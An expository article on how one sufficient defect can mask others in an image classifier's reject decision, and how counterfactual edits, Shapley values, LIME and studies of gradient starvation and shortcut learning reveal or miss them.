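# How one defect hides others in an image classifier's decision, and how counterfactual tests find them

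## When does an image have more than one sufficient cause of rejection?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In factory inspection there may be only two, "accept" and "reject", and the people who run the system usually want to know which feature of a picture led to its rejection. This is fairly easy to determine when the picture has one defect, but if it has several that would each cause rejection on their own, the usual methods can mislead because one defect can hide the others.

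A photograph might show a metal part with a scratch, a dent and a stain, any one of which is enough to scrap the part under the factory's rules. The classifier rejects the part, and the accompanying explanation highlights the scratch. An engineer replaces the scratch with smooth metal in the photograph and runs the classifier again. It still rejects the part, and now the explanation highlights the dent.

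The first explanation may have been right as far as it went, since the scratch could well be enough for a rejection. But anyone who took it to mean that the part would have passed without the scratch was wrong, and nobody has yet heard about the stain. Masking is this hiding of one cause by another, whether from an explanation or from a test. (Many computer vision papers use the same word for covering up pixels, which is a different matter.)

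### Scores, heatmaps and edits

A classifier takes the photograph as input in the form of a grid of numbers and computes a score for "reject". If the score is above a set threshold, the verdict is "reject". The verdict shows only which side of the threshold the score is on, so an edit can lower the score a good deal without changing the verdict.

The classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled, rather than from a handwritten rule for scratches. It comes to depend on certain cues, which are the visible properties it uses to reach a decision. These cues may not match the factory's rules. The rules define what counts as a defect, but whether a defect is a cause of rejection depends on how the classifier uses it.

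A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture to which the score is most sensitive. Some methods calculate how the score would shift if each pixel changed slightly, while others replace whole regions and measure the effect. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) takes two questions from earlier work: what is the smallest region whose removal brings the score down, and what is the smallest region that keeps the score up when the rest of the picture is removed? If a scratch is the only defect, the scratch is the answer to both questions. If the scratch, the dent and the stain are each enough for a rejection, the engineer has to remove all three to get the score below the threshold, but any one of them will keep it above. A method that looks for the smallest region to keep can therefore correctly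 return the scratch alone, even though the classifier also responds to the dent and the stain.

The engineer's change to the photograph is a counterfactual edit, made to find out what the verdict would have been if the picture had been different. The classifier needs a value at every pixel, so the engineer has to replace the scratch with something, which is called infilling. Chang and colleagues compare several kinds: the average colour of the training pictures (typically grey), random noise, a blurred copy of the original, and a plausible patch that a generative model produces from the surrounding picture. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) also describes a method that borrows patches from a picture of the other class, and notes that such pictures are not always available.

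The infill used to cover a region can spoil the test. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, point out that a black patch can make the picture unlike anything in the classifier's training, while a blurred patch can stay so close to the original that the test underestimates the region's importance. They had medical images in mind, but the same problem could arise with metal. A black rectangle on steel might look like a hole, and a blurred scratch is still a mark. Their remedy is to generate a healthy version of the same picture and take the patches from that. The equivalent for steel is a patch of clean metal with matching grain and light.

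### Sufficient and necessary causes

A sufficient cause of rejection is a defect, or a set of defects, that produces the rejection even when the other defects are absent. An isolation test checks directly whether the dent is sufficient by infilling every other defect and seeing whether the classifier still rejects the part. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) makes the idea exact for pixels. It defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that gets the original class when all the other pixels are infilled, and from which no pixels can be removed without losing that class. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts the same kind of definition for medical images. Such a set is a minimal sufficient region, and one image can contain several.

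A necessary cause is one without which the rejection would not have happened. To check for one, the engineer makes the opposite edit, infilling only the scratch, and sees whether the verdict changes. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a case about dismissals from work, Gorsuch (2020) wrote for the US Supreme Court that the test directs us to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome ...".

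The engineer did this with the scratch, and the outcome did not change. If each of the three defects is sufficient for rejection, removing only the dent or only the stain will not change the outcome either. None of the defects then passes the but-for test, and someone who relied on that test alone would have to conclude that nothing on the part caused the rejection.

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes of it are present at the same time. The standard example in philosophy is a firing squad whose soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each shot being enough to kill him. Any one soldier can truthfully claim that the prisoner would have died anyway, but courts do not accept that excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law uses the but-for test as its main explicit test of factual causation, yet holds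 each of several culpable people liable when each person's act was enough for the harm. White and colleagues applied the firing squad example to image classifiers, with patches of an image in place of the soldiers.

Defects mask each other when each is sufficient for rejection, but an image can also have several causes of rejection that are sufficient only together. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes two poisoners, Jane and Julie, and their victim, Bob. If both give him a full lethal dose, neither dose is necessary for his death. Both doses are necessary if each poisoner gives him half that amount. Similarly, the scratch and the stain on the metal part might be so faint that the classifier would reject the part only if it had both. Removing either would then reverse the verdict, so the but-for test would find both causes.

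The legal literature also describes mixed cases. In one, any two of three factors are enough, so no single factor is necessary or sufficient. Three shallow scratches might work this way. In another, one factor is sufficient by itself and a smaller one is neither sufficient nor necessary, like a deep dent with a faint stain beside it. Courts always hold the person responsible for the large factor liable, but they are inconsistent about the small one. Theories of causation differ on whether the small factor is a cause at all.

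Sufficient causes can also overlap. White and colleagues built a set of artificial pictures in which a picture counts as diseased if it has a large ellipse containing a square and also has either a small ellipse with a thin outline or a triangle. A picture with all of these features has two sufficient causes for the disease label, and the square is part of both. The square therefore passes the but-for test, while the triangle and the thin outline each fail it.

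A set of edits that reverses a verdict is a minimal counterfactual if none of the edits can be left out. The metal part with three sufficient defects has only one minimal counterfactual, which is to infill the scratch, the dent and the stain together. It has at least three minimal sufficient regions, one for each defect. The two faint marks, however, form a single sufficient set, and there are two minimal counterfactuals because infilling either mark alone reverses the verdict.

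None of this means much unless the classifier accepts the part once all three defects are gone. If it rejects the clean part because of the lighting or the background, any defect the engineer tests in isolation will appear sufficient for rejection. Kelly and Chockler allow for images that keep their class even when every pixel is infilled, and their definition then returns the empty set as the explanation.

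Whether a cause is sufficient also depends on how the outcome is defined. White and colleagues define it as a probability of disease above 0.99, because they hold that overdetermining causes should all have nearly the same effect, but they let the user choose another level. If the scratch alone drives the score very high and the stain alone raises it just over the threshold, both are sufficient for "reject", but only the scratch is sufficient for "reject with near certainty". For someone who wants to know why the part was scrapped, the relevant outcome is "reject".

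A defect that is sufficient alone may not be sufficient when other defects are present. Kelly and Chockler show a small set of pixels that a classifier labels "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to a kind of newt, but the whole photograph is labelled "ladybug" again. Similarly, adding a second defect does not necessarily make a classifier more likely to reject a part. A stain across a dent, for example, might hide the shadow by which the classifier detects the dent.

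### Three classifiers that give the same first answer

When the engineer first sees the verdict "reject" with the scratch highlighted, at least three different things could be going on.

The heatmap may be an incomplete explanation, showing only the defect with the largest effect even though all three raise the classifier's score.

The score may instead depend only on the worst defect, so that the dent and the stain add nothing while the scratch is there. Once the scratch is gone, the score depends on the dent. This resembles what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup cause remains inactive. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of an assassin who holds his fire when he sees his partner shoot. A heatmap that shows only the scratch then accurately represents the decision, but it is a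 poor guide to what would happen if the scratch were repaired.

Alternatively, the classifier may never have learned to use dents or stains, perhaps because nearly every rejected part in its training pictures had a scratch. In that case the heatmap is complete and the fault is in the classifier, which will pass a dented part if it has no scratch.

The verdicts that the engineer would see in each case, assuming clean infills, are these:

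| The classifier responds to | Original photograph | Scratch infilled | Only the dent left | Only the stain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three defects at once | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| the strongest defect present | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| scratches only | reject | accept | accept | accept |

Removing the scratch is enough to expose a classifier that detects only scratches, because it would then pass the part. In the running example, the part failed again after this edit, with the dent highlighted. This classifier has evidently learned something about dents, unless the infill left a smear near the dent that caused the rejection. It may still have learned nothing about stains. To find out, the engineer has to isolate the stain, or remove the dent as well, and run the classifier again.

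The top two rows are identical, and no further isolation tests will separate them, because an isolation test removes the competition that distinguishes the two classifiers. Dyrkolbotn remarks that removing known causes one after another will eventually reveal any possible cause, but his definition of a possible cause includes both idle backups and causes that were active all along. The difference hardly matters to the person repairing the part, who has to fix all three defects either way. It matters for the claim "the part was rejected because of the dent", which is much easier to defend if the dent was raising the score in the original photograph, as overdetermination in the strict sense requires.

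### Separate defects and parts of one object

Much of the research on sufficient regions uses photographs of a single object. Kelly and Chockler's examples include a ladybug and a washbasin. Chang and colleagues use a goose, and infill its head and its body separately to see how the score changes. If the head alone gets the label "goose", and so does the body alone, the formal definitions give the picture two sufficient regions, just as they do for a picture of a part with a scratch and a dent.

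The goose and the damaged part differ in how the edit affects what is true of the object. A goose with its head hidden is still a goose, so a classifier that still calls it one is correct. The head and body are two pieces of evidence for one fact, whereas the scratch and the dent are separate facts. Each kind of damage has its own origin and needs its own repair, and either can occur without the other. A goose's head rarely appears without its body, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has nearly always seen the two together.

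Counting is also more arbitrary for objects. One can divide a goose into two regions or twenty, and the number of sufficient regions will depend on the division. On David Lewis's account of causal dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, cause and effect must be distinct events, neither a part of the other. A similar rule for regions would prevent counting a scratch and its left half as two causes. It would still allow counting the left and right halves, which do not overlap and might each be enough for a rejection. Recognising the two halves as one scratch takes knowledge about metal parts that the pixels alone do not supply. Medical images often fall in between. White and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and used an algorithm to divide each X-ray into segments. Two segments that are each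 sufficient may show fluid in two separate places or neighbouring parts of the same pool.

The infill also behaves differently. If the hole is where a goose's head should be and the body is still visible, a generative model that fills the hole from its surroundings will tend to paint something like a head, which restores the evidence the edit was supposed to remove. A dent is surrounded mostly by clean metal, so the model is more likely to fill the hole with clean metal, at least if the hole covers the whole dent and leaves no rim for the model to extend.

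## Why can removing one defect leave the verdict unchanged?

When the engineer removed the scratch, the classifier still rejected the part. The edit may have lowered the score a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how the classifier combines evidence from several defects. Two simple scoring rules illustrate the difference. Parts of real networks behave much like one rule or the other, although no real classifier computes a neat, separate number for each defect.

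Suppose the scratch is worth 9 points, the dent 7 and the stain 6. Suppose also that a clean part scores −5 and the classifier rejects any part scoring above 0. Starting from −5, the additive rule adds the values of all the defects present, while the maximum rule adds only the largest value. Most classifiers also turn the raw score into a probability. The usual formula for two classes is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 0.5 at a score of 0 and approaches 1 as the score rises.

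| Defects in the photograph | Additive score | Probability | Maximum score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 17 | nearly 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| dent and stain | 8 | 0.9997 | 2 | 0.88 |
| scratch and stain | 10 | 0.99995 | 4 | 0.98 |
| scratch and dent | 11 | 0.99998 | 4 | 0.98 |
| scratch only | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| dent only | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| stain only | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
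| none | −5 | 0.007 | −5 | 0.007 |

Each defect alone scores above 0, and testing defects in isolation cannot distinguish the additive rule from the maximum rule. Removing only the dent distinguishes them because it lowers the additive score by 7 points and leaves the maximum score unchanged.

### Saturation

Under the additive rule, removing the scratch takes away 9 of the 17 points, but the probability falls only from nearly 1 to 0.9997. An engineer who sees only the probability would think the scratch hardly mattered. The formula is almost flat at high scores, so large changes in the score barely change the probability, an effect called saturation.

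The probabilities become more misleading if the engineer keeps removing defects and credits each one with the fall that follows. The scratch gets 0.0003, the dent 0.27 and the stain 0.72. The stain is the weakest defect, but it gets most of the credit because the engineer removed it last.

Removing one defect at a time from the original photograph gives the opposite distortion. The probability drops by about 0.00034 without the scratch, 0.000045 without the dent and 0.000017 without the stain. Heatmap software often scales its colours to the largest value in the picture, so the scratch would look seven times as important as the dent and twenty times as important as the stain, although they contribute 9, 7 and 6 to the raw score. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier detects only scratches.

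One remedy is to explain the raw score instead of the probability, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends for its explanation method, DeepLIFT. In the paper's example, a cue that adds 50 to the raw score gets a credit of 0.5 for the probability when it is the only cue. If it adds 100 instead and a second cue also adds 100, its credit falls to 0.25, because the probability could not rise any further and the two cues split the same increase.

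The raw score, before it is converted to a probability, can level off too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports tests on Inception, an image classification network, that scaled pictures from zero to full intensity. For most pictures, the output had levelled off by a fifth of full intensity. The raw scores and the outputs of intermediate layers also levelled off.

Shrikumar and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen inside a network. A unit adds two inputs but caps its output at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. If the metal classifier similarly capped the total value of the defects at 6, the photograph would score 1 with any one, any two, or all three defects, so removing a single defect would not change even the raw score.

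### Maximum steps in networks

Many image classifiers contain steps that follow the maximum rule. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture and records how well each location matches. Max pooling divides that record into neighbourhoods and keeps only the highest value in each. Some networks pool over the whole picture, so only the best match sets the output.

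Pooling compares the matches of one filter, so two scratches compete directly. A scratch and a dent compete only if some filter responds to both, or if a later step takes the maximum across different filters, as maxout units do. An inspection system would follow the maximum rule exactly if it scored each patch of the photograph separately and used the highest score as the score for the whole part.

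Designers can avoid these steps. Shrikumar and colleagues built a handwritten digit classifier that used larger filter strides instead of pooling and saw no drop in performance. Their DNA sequence classifier averaged the matches over all positions. Averaging lets every match contribute, as the additive rule does, but later layers can still saturate.

### Gradients and single removals

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Here the inputs are each defect's strength, from 0 (clean metal) to 1 (the defect as photographed). Under the additive rule, the gradients of the raw score are 9, 7 and 6 for the scratch, dent and stain. Under the maximum rule they are 9, 0 and 0, because making the dent or stain slightly fainter doesn't change the score while the scratch is the largest defect.

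The gradient for the scratch is also a poor guide to how much a repair would lower the score. Turning down the scratch's dial lowers the maximum score at a rate of 9, but only until the dent becomes the largest defect, so removing the scratch completely lowers the score by only 2. Under the maximum rule, removing the scratch, the dent or the stain alone lowers the score by 2, 0 and 0 respectively, and the dent and the stain again appear irrelevant.

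Both methods test the photograph only while the competing defects are present. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) explains the error with the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both values seem irrelevant. Each defect fails the but-for test in the same way.

Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the picture changes from a blank or clean version to the original, solves the problem for a saturated sum but not for a maximum. If all three dials turn up together, the scratch is the largest defect throughout, so it gets 9 and the other two get 0. Shrikumar and colleagues studied the opposite case, a step that outputs the smaller of two inputs, and found that integrated gradients and several related methods gave all the credit to one input. They devised a rule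 that splits the credit equally there, but listed maximum steps among their open questions.

### Shapley values

Their rule approximates the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the defects, and the payoff is the amount by which the score exceeds that of a clean part.

To compute it, start with a clean part and add the defects one at a time, noting how much each raises the score. Do this for every possible order and take the average for each defect. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write it as

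φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of defects, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of defects that come before defect i in an order, and v is the payoff.

The order makes no difference under the additive rule, so the values are 9, 7 and 6. There are six orders to go through under the maximum rule:

| Order of adding | Scratch adds | Dent adds | Stain adds |
|---|---|---|---|
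| scratch, dent, stain | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| scratch, stain, dent | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| dent, scratch, stain | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| dent, stain, scratch | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| stain, scratch, dent | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| stain, dent, scratch | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The dent and the stain now get some credit, because in some orders they come before the scratch. The Shapley values add up to 9, the difference between the original score of 4 and the clean score of −5. However, a defect's Shapley value does not measure the effect of repairing that defect alone. Removing only the stain leaves the score unchanged, even though the stain's Shapley value is 2.

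If the payoff is the verdict itself (1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept"), each defect gets one third under either rule. The first defect added changes the verdict from "accept" to "reject", and the others add nothing. Each defect comes first in two of the six orders.

Suppose a different part has three faint marks, and the classifier rejects it only because it has all three. In each order of adding the marks, the last one gets all the credit, so each mark again averages one third. The verdict's Shapley values are therefore the same for a part that needs three repairs and a part that needs only one. This seems to me the most serious limitation for the engineer, who would have to check the verdicts for the intermediate pictures to tell the two parts apart.

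The values also depend on what counts as an absent feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several options, including a fixed baseline, like the clean metal used here, and averages over many samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all possible inputs. The average output of "OR" is then three quarters, so the two inputs in "1 OR 1" share the remaining quarter and get one eighth each. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, each would get one half.

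Shapley values also depend on what counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate of one feature can change the Shapley values of the others, even though the model makes the same predictions. If the engineer counts the two halves of the scratch as separate defects, and each half is sufficient for the verdict, there are four players and each gets a quarter of the credit. The scratch as a whole then gets half the credit instead of a third.

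### Why a linear surrogate misfits an "or"

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a classifier's output for one picture by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of that picture. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. It makes many copies of the picture (1,000 by default), switching each patch on or off at random with equal probability, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits the surrogate, a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are on. The patches with the largest positive weights, usually five, become the explanation.

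Unlike single removal, this procedure tests combinations. If each defect occupies one patch, about one copy in eight has none of the three. But a weighted sum gives each patch the same effect whatever else is in the picture. It therefore cannot reproduce a verdict that changes when the first defect is added to a clean part and stays the same when the next two are added.

By default, LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If all copies count equally, a patch's coefficient in Garreau and Mardaoui's formula is twice the difference between the average output when the patch is on and the average output overall. For the verdict on the metal part, those averages are 1 and 7/8, so each defect gets a coefficient of 1/4. The best-fitting sum gives 0.5 for a clean part and 1.25 for a part with all three defects, while the true values are 0 and 1.

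The part with three faint marks, all needed for rejection, also gives coefficients of 1/4. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when a detector responds only to a whole shape covering p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1/4 for three patches. They found similar values in experiments on a handwritten digit. The fitted sums for the two metal parts differ only in the constant term, which is 0.5 for the "or" and −0.25 for the "and". The usual display of highlighted patches leaves this term out.

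LIME recovers 9, 7 and 6 exactly from the raw additive score, because that score is a weighted sum. From the maximum score it gets 4, 2 and 1.5, with a constant of −1.75. For a part with only the stain, this surrogate predicts −0.25, which means "accept". The classifier gives the same part a score of 1 and rejects it. If LIME put nearly all its weight on the copies closest to the original, its coefficients would approach the single-removal results of 2, 0 and 0.

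The misfit can be detected. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes measuring how well the surrogate fits the network's outputs for each picture and using that fit to interpret the LIME map. The equally weighted sum accounts for only 3/7 of the variance in the verdict, or about 43%, for both the three-way "or" and the three-way "and". A poor fit is therefore a sign that the defects interact, but it does not show how.

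*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method, lists an overly simple surrogate among the causes of poor fidelity, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes a more flexible one. Even an ordinary decision tree can represent the "or" perfectly: reject if there is a scratch; if not, reject if there is a dent; if not, reject if there is a stain. But people usually explain a tree's decision by following the path that the example takes through it. For the original photograph, that path is "there is a scratch, so reject", and the explanation still names only the scratch even though the surrogate fits perfectly.

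LIME's default infill can also fail to remove a stain, because it replaces a patch with the patch's own average colour. Superpixels group pixels of similar colour, so a uniform stain may fill a patch of its own, and averaging that patch leaves the stain in place.

### Every counterfactual must touch every sufficient set

The relation between sufficient causes and counterfactual edits follows from the classifier's verdicts alone, so it does not depend on a scoring rule or an explanation method.

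*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient set as a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if no member can be left out. The paper proves that each sufficient set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal counterfactuals, and that each minimal counterfactual is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient sets. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

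The proof for defects takes two steps. We assume for now that adding a defect never makes the classifier accept a part it would otherwise reject.

- Suppose the engineer's edits miss some sufficient set entirely. All the defects in that set are still in the photograph, and they are enough for rejection, so the verdict is still "reject". Any edits that change the verdict must therefore remove at least one defect from every sufficient set.
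- Suppose the edits do remove at least one defect from every sufficient set, and the classifier still rejects the part. The remaining defects must then be enough for rejection, so they contain a sufficient set that the edits missed. That contradicts the starting point, so the classifier must accept the part.

The scratch, the dent and the stain each form a sufficient set on their own. A counterfactual must remove at least one defect from every sufficient set, so the only minimal counterfactual removes all three. Ignatiev and colleagues note that a feature can change a prediction on its own if and only if it occurs in every sufficient set. No defect here occurs in all three sets, so the but-for test fails.

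A minimal counterfactual also gives a lower limit on the number of sufficient sets. Suppose it consists of three edits. Restoring any one of the three defects brings the rejection back, so some sufficient set includes that defect and neither of the other two. There are therefore at least three different sufficient sets, even if the engineer has never tested a defect in isolation.

The sets depend on which outcome needs explaining. If the outcome is a probability above 0.99, the level White and colleagues used for disease, the score under the additive rule must exceed about 4.6. No defect reaches that alone, but any two do, so the sufficient sets are the three pairs. To bring the probability below 0.99, the engineer has to remove two of the three defects, and it doesn't matter which two.

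"Minimal" can also have two meanings. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) distinguishes counterfactuals in which every change is needed from those with the fewest changes overall. In White and colleagues' artificial pictures, removing the shared square changes the label, and so does removing the triangle and the thin outline together. A search for the fewest edits finds only the square.

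The assumption about added defects fails if a stain hides the dent's shadow and the classifier accepts a part with both defects. If the part also has a scratch, removing only the scratch gets it accepted, although the dent is still there and passed an isolation test. Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem still holds because their definition is stricter than the isolation test, which checks only the case in which everything else is clean. Under their definition, the dent does not guarantee rejection if a stain can cancel its effect.

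In at least some kinds of model, a decision often has several sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for classifiers built from decision trees on six datasets of tabular records, such as loan and criminal justice data. The average number of sets per record ranged from 1.8 to 59.2 across datasets. The minimal counterfactuals averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features. These were small models with discrete inputs, for which a program can check every case, so the results are weak evidence about photographs.

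Some definitions of causation already take the combined edit into account. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe three arsonists who each drop a match in a forest that needs only one match to burn down. Under the definition they use, the actual cause is all three matches together, because all three would have to change to save the forest. Each match is only part of the cause. By the same reasoning, the cause of the metal part's rejection is the scratch, the dent and the stain together.

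Bertossi gives each feature a responsibility score, adapted from Chockler and Halpern. In its basic form, the score is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal counterfactual that includes the feature. Each of the three sufficient defects scores 1/3. If three faint marks are sufficient only together, each scores 1, because removing any one of them gets the part accepted.

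## Why do trained classifiers rely on the easiest defect to detect?

The classifier in the scoring examples had learned to detect all three defects. The "scratches only" classifier described earlier never learned to detect dents and stains, because training changes a network mainly in response to the photographs it still gets wrong. Once the network can label nearly every photograph correctly from scratches alone, it has few photographs left from which to learn about the other two defects.

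### How an easy cue slows the learning of a harder one

A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output for a photograph is from the correct label, and gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With two classes, the usual choice is the logistic loss, which equals log(1 + e^(−score)) for a part labelled "reject".

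Suppose the score is a baseline plus a weighted sum of signals, one for each defect. A single photograph of a rejected part then changes a defect's weight by

learning rate × signal × 1/(1 + e^score).

The last factor is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 when the score is 0 and about 0.007 when the score is 5. Once the scratch has raised the score to 5, training on that photograph changes the dent's weight about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The dent is still just as visible, but using it would barely improve the classifier's answer.

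A stronger signal increases a defect's contribution to the score in two ways. Suppose every rejected part in a training set has both a scratch and a dent, and the scratch produces a signal of 3 and the dent a signal of 1. If both weights start at zero, the scratch's weight grows three times as fast and multiplies a signal three times as large, so the scratch contributes nine times as many points as the dent throughout training. When the scratch contributes 9 points, the dent contributes 1. If a clean part scores −5, as before, a part with both defects then scores 5, and its photograph has almost no further effect on the weights. A part with only a dent scores −4, so the classifier accepts it.

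If the training set also includes a photograph of a part with only a dent, labelled "reject", its score of −4 makes the last factor 0.98, so it changes the dent's weight almost 150 times as much as a photograph with both defects does. If one rejected part in a hundred had only a dent, that photograph would change the dent's weight more than the other ninety-nine combined (0.98 against 0.66). The dent's weight therefore depends mainly on how often dents appear without scratches. If the same accident usually causes both kinds of damage, a factory could have thousands of photographs of dented parts and still end up with a classifier that barely responds to dents.

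In a deep network, the earlier layers also have to learn to detect dents before later layers can use that signal. The same shrinking factor multiplies the updates to those earlier layers, so a detector that takes longer to form may barely develop.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second. The network learned the second feature more slowly because the first had already reduced the gradient.

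Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the analysis to features that differ in strength. They proved, under restrictive assumptions, that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning affects each other, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. But they saw the same effect in an ordinary small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate the groups, the network used only the points' horizontal position. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the groups, it used both the horizontal and vertical positions. Longer training, dropout and several other standard adjustments did not make the network use both in the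 first case.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the square of the score, which discourages the network from becoming very confident because of one cue. They tested it by training networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with the digits coloured red or green. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 23.7% of the test digits correctly, compared with 68.4% for one trained with the penalty and 73.0% for one that saw only grey digits.

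The penalised network still used colour. It and the ordinary network both classified only 9.4% of blank coloured images correctly, so it had learned colour and shape together, and it followed shape when the two disagreed. The result is weaker because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images and used the test images to tune the penalty. The mislabelling made colour a better predictor than shape in training, so the ordinary network's preference for colour was partly justified.

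### Simple cues and large ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made two features equally predictive of an image's class in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle below. In one class the digit was always 0 and the vehicle a car; in the other the digit was always 1 and the vehicle a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, although the digits were much easier to distinguish than the vehicles.

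Each image had a digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. To find out which half a trained network used, researchers replaced one half with the corresponding half of a random image. Four common network designs could no longer tell the classes apart when the digit was replaced. Replacing the vehicle had no effect, even though one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone.

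The raw scores also stayed essentially the same when the vehicle changed. Saturation cannot explain that, because if a network used the vehicle but was already certain of its answer, its raw score would normally still shift somewhat. These networks correspond to the "scratches only" classifier.

The same researchers built artificial data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the classes, while the classes alternated in bands along each complex feature. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks did not help, because they all learned the same simple feature.

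Simplicity is hard to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial datasets for this reason. It is much easier to tell which feature is simpler when an image combines a digit and a vehicle than when a photograph shows a scratch beside a dent.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a cue predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). In one experiment, they made images containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and varied the sizes of the shapes. When both colours were 90% predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the size difference was large enough, it relied more on the larger shape even if the smaller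 one was the better predictor. This suggests that a classifier for metal parts could rely more on a long scratch than on a pinhole, even if the pinhole is a more reliable reason for scrapping the part.

They also compared types of network on purely numerical data. Linear models showed little bias towards the more available cue, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and greater depth increased it. The linear model in the nine-to-one example above behaves differently because its cues always occur together. In these experiments, the cues sometimes pointed to different classes, and those cases trained the linear models to weigh each cue correctly.

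Measures of availability can miss a hidden cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes such a measure and tests it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It reports that when several shortcuts affect the label, the measure fails to detect one that the network learns later than the others.

### Suppressing one shortcut and exposing another

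A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not reliably elsewhere, such as the background behind an object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when images contain two shortcuts. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

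A network trained the ordinary way reached 97.6% accuracy on images like those in training. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class. They repeated the test on networks trained with labels for only one of the shortcuts, using group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups of images with the most errors.

| Training method | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
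|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |

The ordinary network had learned both shortcuts, and each partly hid the other. Changing only the background and changing only the object lowered accuracy by a combined 26.5 points, while changing both at once lowered it by 69.2. The second and third rows show that correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. This effect gave the paper its title, which refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

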